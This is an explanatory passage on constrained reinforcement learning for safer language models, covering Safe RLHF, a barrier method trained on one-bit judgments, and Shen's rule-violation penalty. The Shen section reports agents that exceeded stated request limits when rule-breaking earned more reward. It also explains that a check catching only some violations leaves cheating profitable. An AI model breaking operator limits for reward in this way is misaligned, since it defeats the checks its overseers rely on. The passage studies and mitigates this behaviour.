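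The size of the scores depends on how often judgments vary. If everyone always agreed, larger scores would always fit the data better, a problem logistic models also have with perfectly separated labels.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limit the average cost instead, using the Lagrangian method. Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose nine answers out of ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 6. The average is −0.3, which meets a limit of zero, although workers would almost certainly label the tenth answer harmful. Dai and colleagues add a constant to the average cost, which can make the limit stricter.

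The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. After the first round, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training set. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

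### Staying within the limits during training

A Lagrangian method can exceed its limits while the penalty weight λ is still adjusting. The method of Chen and colleagues, introduced earlier, is meant to prevent this without training a cost model. It uses three kinds of one-bit answers:

- which of two answers is more helpful;
- which of two answers is less harmful;
- whether a single answer meets a given harm limit.

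For each kind, a known curve called a link function connects the underlying difference or margin to the probability of each reply. The method reverses this curve to estimate the difference or margin from the shares of replies. If the curve is logistic and 48 of 64 judges say that an answer meets the limit, the estimated margin is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If all 64 said so, the formula would give infinity, so the method replaces the far ends of the curve with straight lines.

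It averages these margins over many answers and subtracts an allowance for error. Adding the logarithms of the margins, as described in the previous section, gives the objective

expected helpfulness + η × (sum of ln(margin) over all limits)

where η is a small positive constant. The slope of ln(margin) is 1/margin, so the push away from a limit is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.05 as at 0.5. The method also chooses each update so that no margin can shrink by more than half.

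The method tries slightly altered versions of the policy to find out which way to adjust it, and the guarantee covers these trial versions too. The paired random events are easy to arrange for a language model, though a robot could hardly reproduce them. The starting policy can be a model that has already had some safety training.

Chen and colleagues compared it with a Lagrangian-style method that learns from the same kind of feedback:

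| Test | Smallest margin, barrier method | Smallest margin, Lagrangian-style | Lagrangian-style policies over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-state task, 64 judges per question | +0.052 | −0.118 | 66.6% |
| Six-state task, 8 judges per question | +0.048 | −0.179 | 68.9% |
| Language model, 256 judges per question | +0.025 | −0.51 | 43.5% |

The language model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with only eight adjustable parameters. Its helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the barrier method and to 2.94 with the other method. Staying within the limit therefore meant a smaller gain in helpfulness.

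The judges were simulated, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Each round used 1,024 answers to estimate the margin and 512 pairs to estimate the direction, with 256 judges per question. Real people could hardly replace the simulated judges, because 300 rounds with one harm limit require about 157 million judgments.

The tests also can't have used the error allowance from the proof. With 2,048 episodes per round, as in the first row, the paper's formula gives an allowance of more than 40, while the starting margins were at most 0.52. Subtracting the allowance would have left no positive margin, so the method could not have started. The results suggest that the barrier works in practice, but they don't test the guarantee.

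### When a program supplies the label

Automatic checks avoid the cost of human judgments. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained language-model agents on workflows such as completing jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but agents could exceed it and earned more reward when they did.

At the end of each attempt, a program checked the full record of what the agent had done. The training reward was

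task reward − λ × (1 if the agent broke any rule, otherwise 0)

with λ = 1. One bit covered the whole attempt, and the method made no effort to find the step at fault. It left that to ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more or less likely according to the total reward.

The penalty can work only if it is larger, on average, than the advantage of breaking the rules. Suppose the best honest attempt earns 0.7 and the best dishonest one earns 1.0. A penalty of 1 removes the incentive to cheat if the program catches every violation. If it caught only one violation in four, the average penalty would be 0.25, which is less than the 0.3 gained by cheating.

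Shen tested a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 24 tasks with two attempts each. "Safe completion" means finishing the task without ever breaking a rule.

| Measure | Base model | Trained on task reward | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, restricted permission | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, restricted permission | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, expanded permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

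Training on task reward alone made the agent more productive, but it also broke the rules much more often, even though the reward measured real work. With the penalty, the agent broke the rules in four of 48 attempts. When allowed more requests, it did nearly as much work as the agent trained on task reward alone, so it had not simply learned to limit its requests.

Penalty training carried over to some tasks with different rules. In one set, the agent had to renew its evidence or approval when the requirements changed partway through. Safe completion was 89.1% after penalty training on other tasks, compared with 53.1% after training on task reward alone.

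These results depend on complete and correct checks. Shen could ensure this by designing the tasks and the checks together, but the vacuuming robot's owner has no program that can check its behaviour this way. Shen also notes that nobody can list every real requirement in advance, so an agent would have to generalise beyond the rules it trained on.

### Which guarantees cover the learning phase?

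| Method | Guarantee during learning | Guarantee for the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLSF | None | Within budget if it meets the learned cost limit, the labels are correct and the feedback covers every state |
| TraCeS | None | Approximate, if the violation estimates are accurate |
| PreSa | None needed, since it learns from recorded data | None for the policy's own behaviour |
| PbCRL | None | Converges to a local optimum under the learned constraint |
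| Safe RLHF | None | None; it aims for a limit on average cost |
| Chen and colleagues | Every policy meets its average limits, with high probability | The same, with near-optimal helpfulness |
| Shen's penalty | None | None; only test results |

Gong and colleagues prove that PreSa's safety score on the recorded segments is close to its score on new segments from the same source, and conclude that a policy with a good score will stay safe in use. But once the policy acts, it creates its own situations, which may differ from the recorded ones, and the proof doesn't cover that difference.

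Even the guarantee by Chen and colleagues applies to averages, so a policy that meets every limit can still give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Such an answer may do little damage during training if only an annotator reads it. But Chen and colleagues argue that developers may also evaluate, inspect or deploy policies from the middle of training, and a limit that holds only at the end would not cover those policies.
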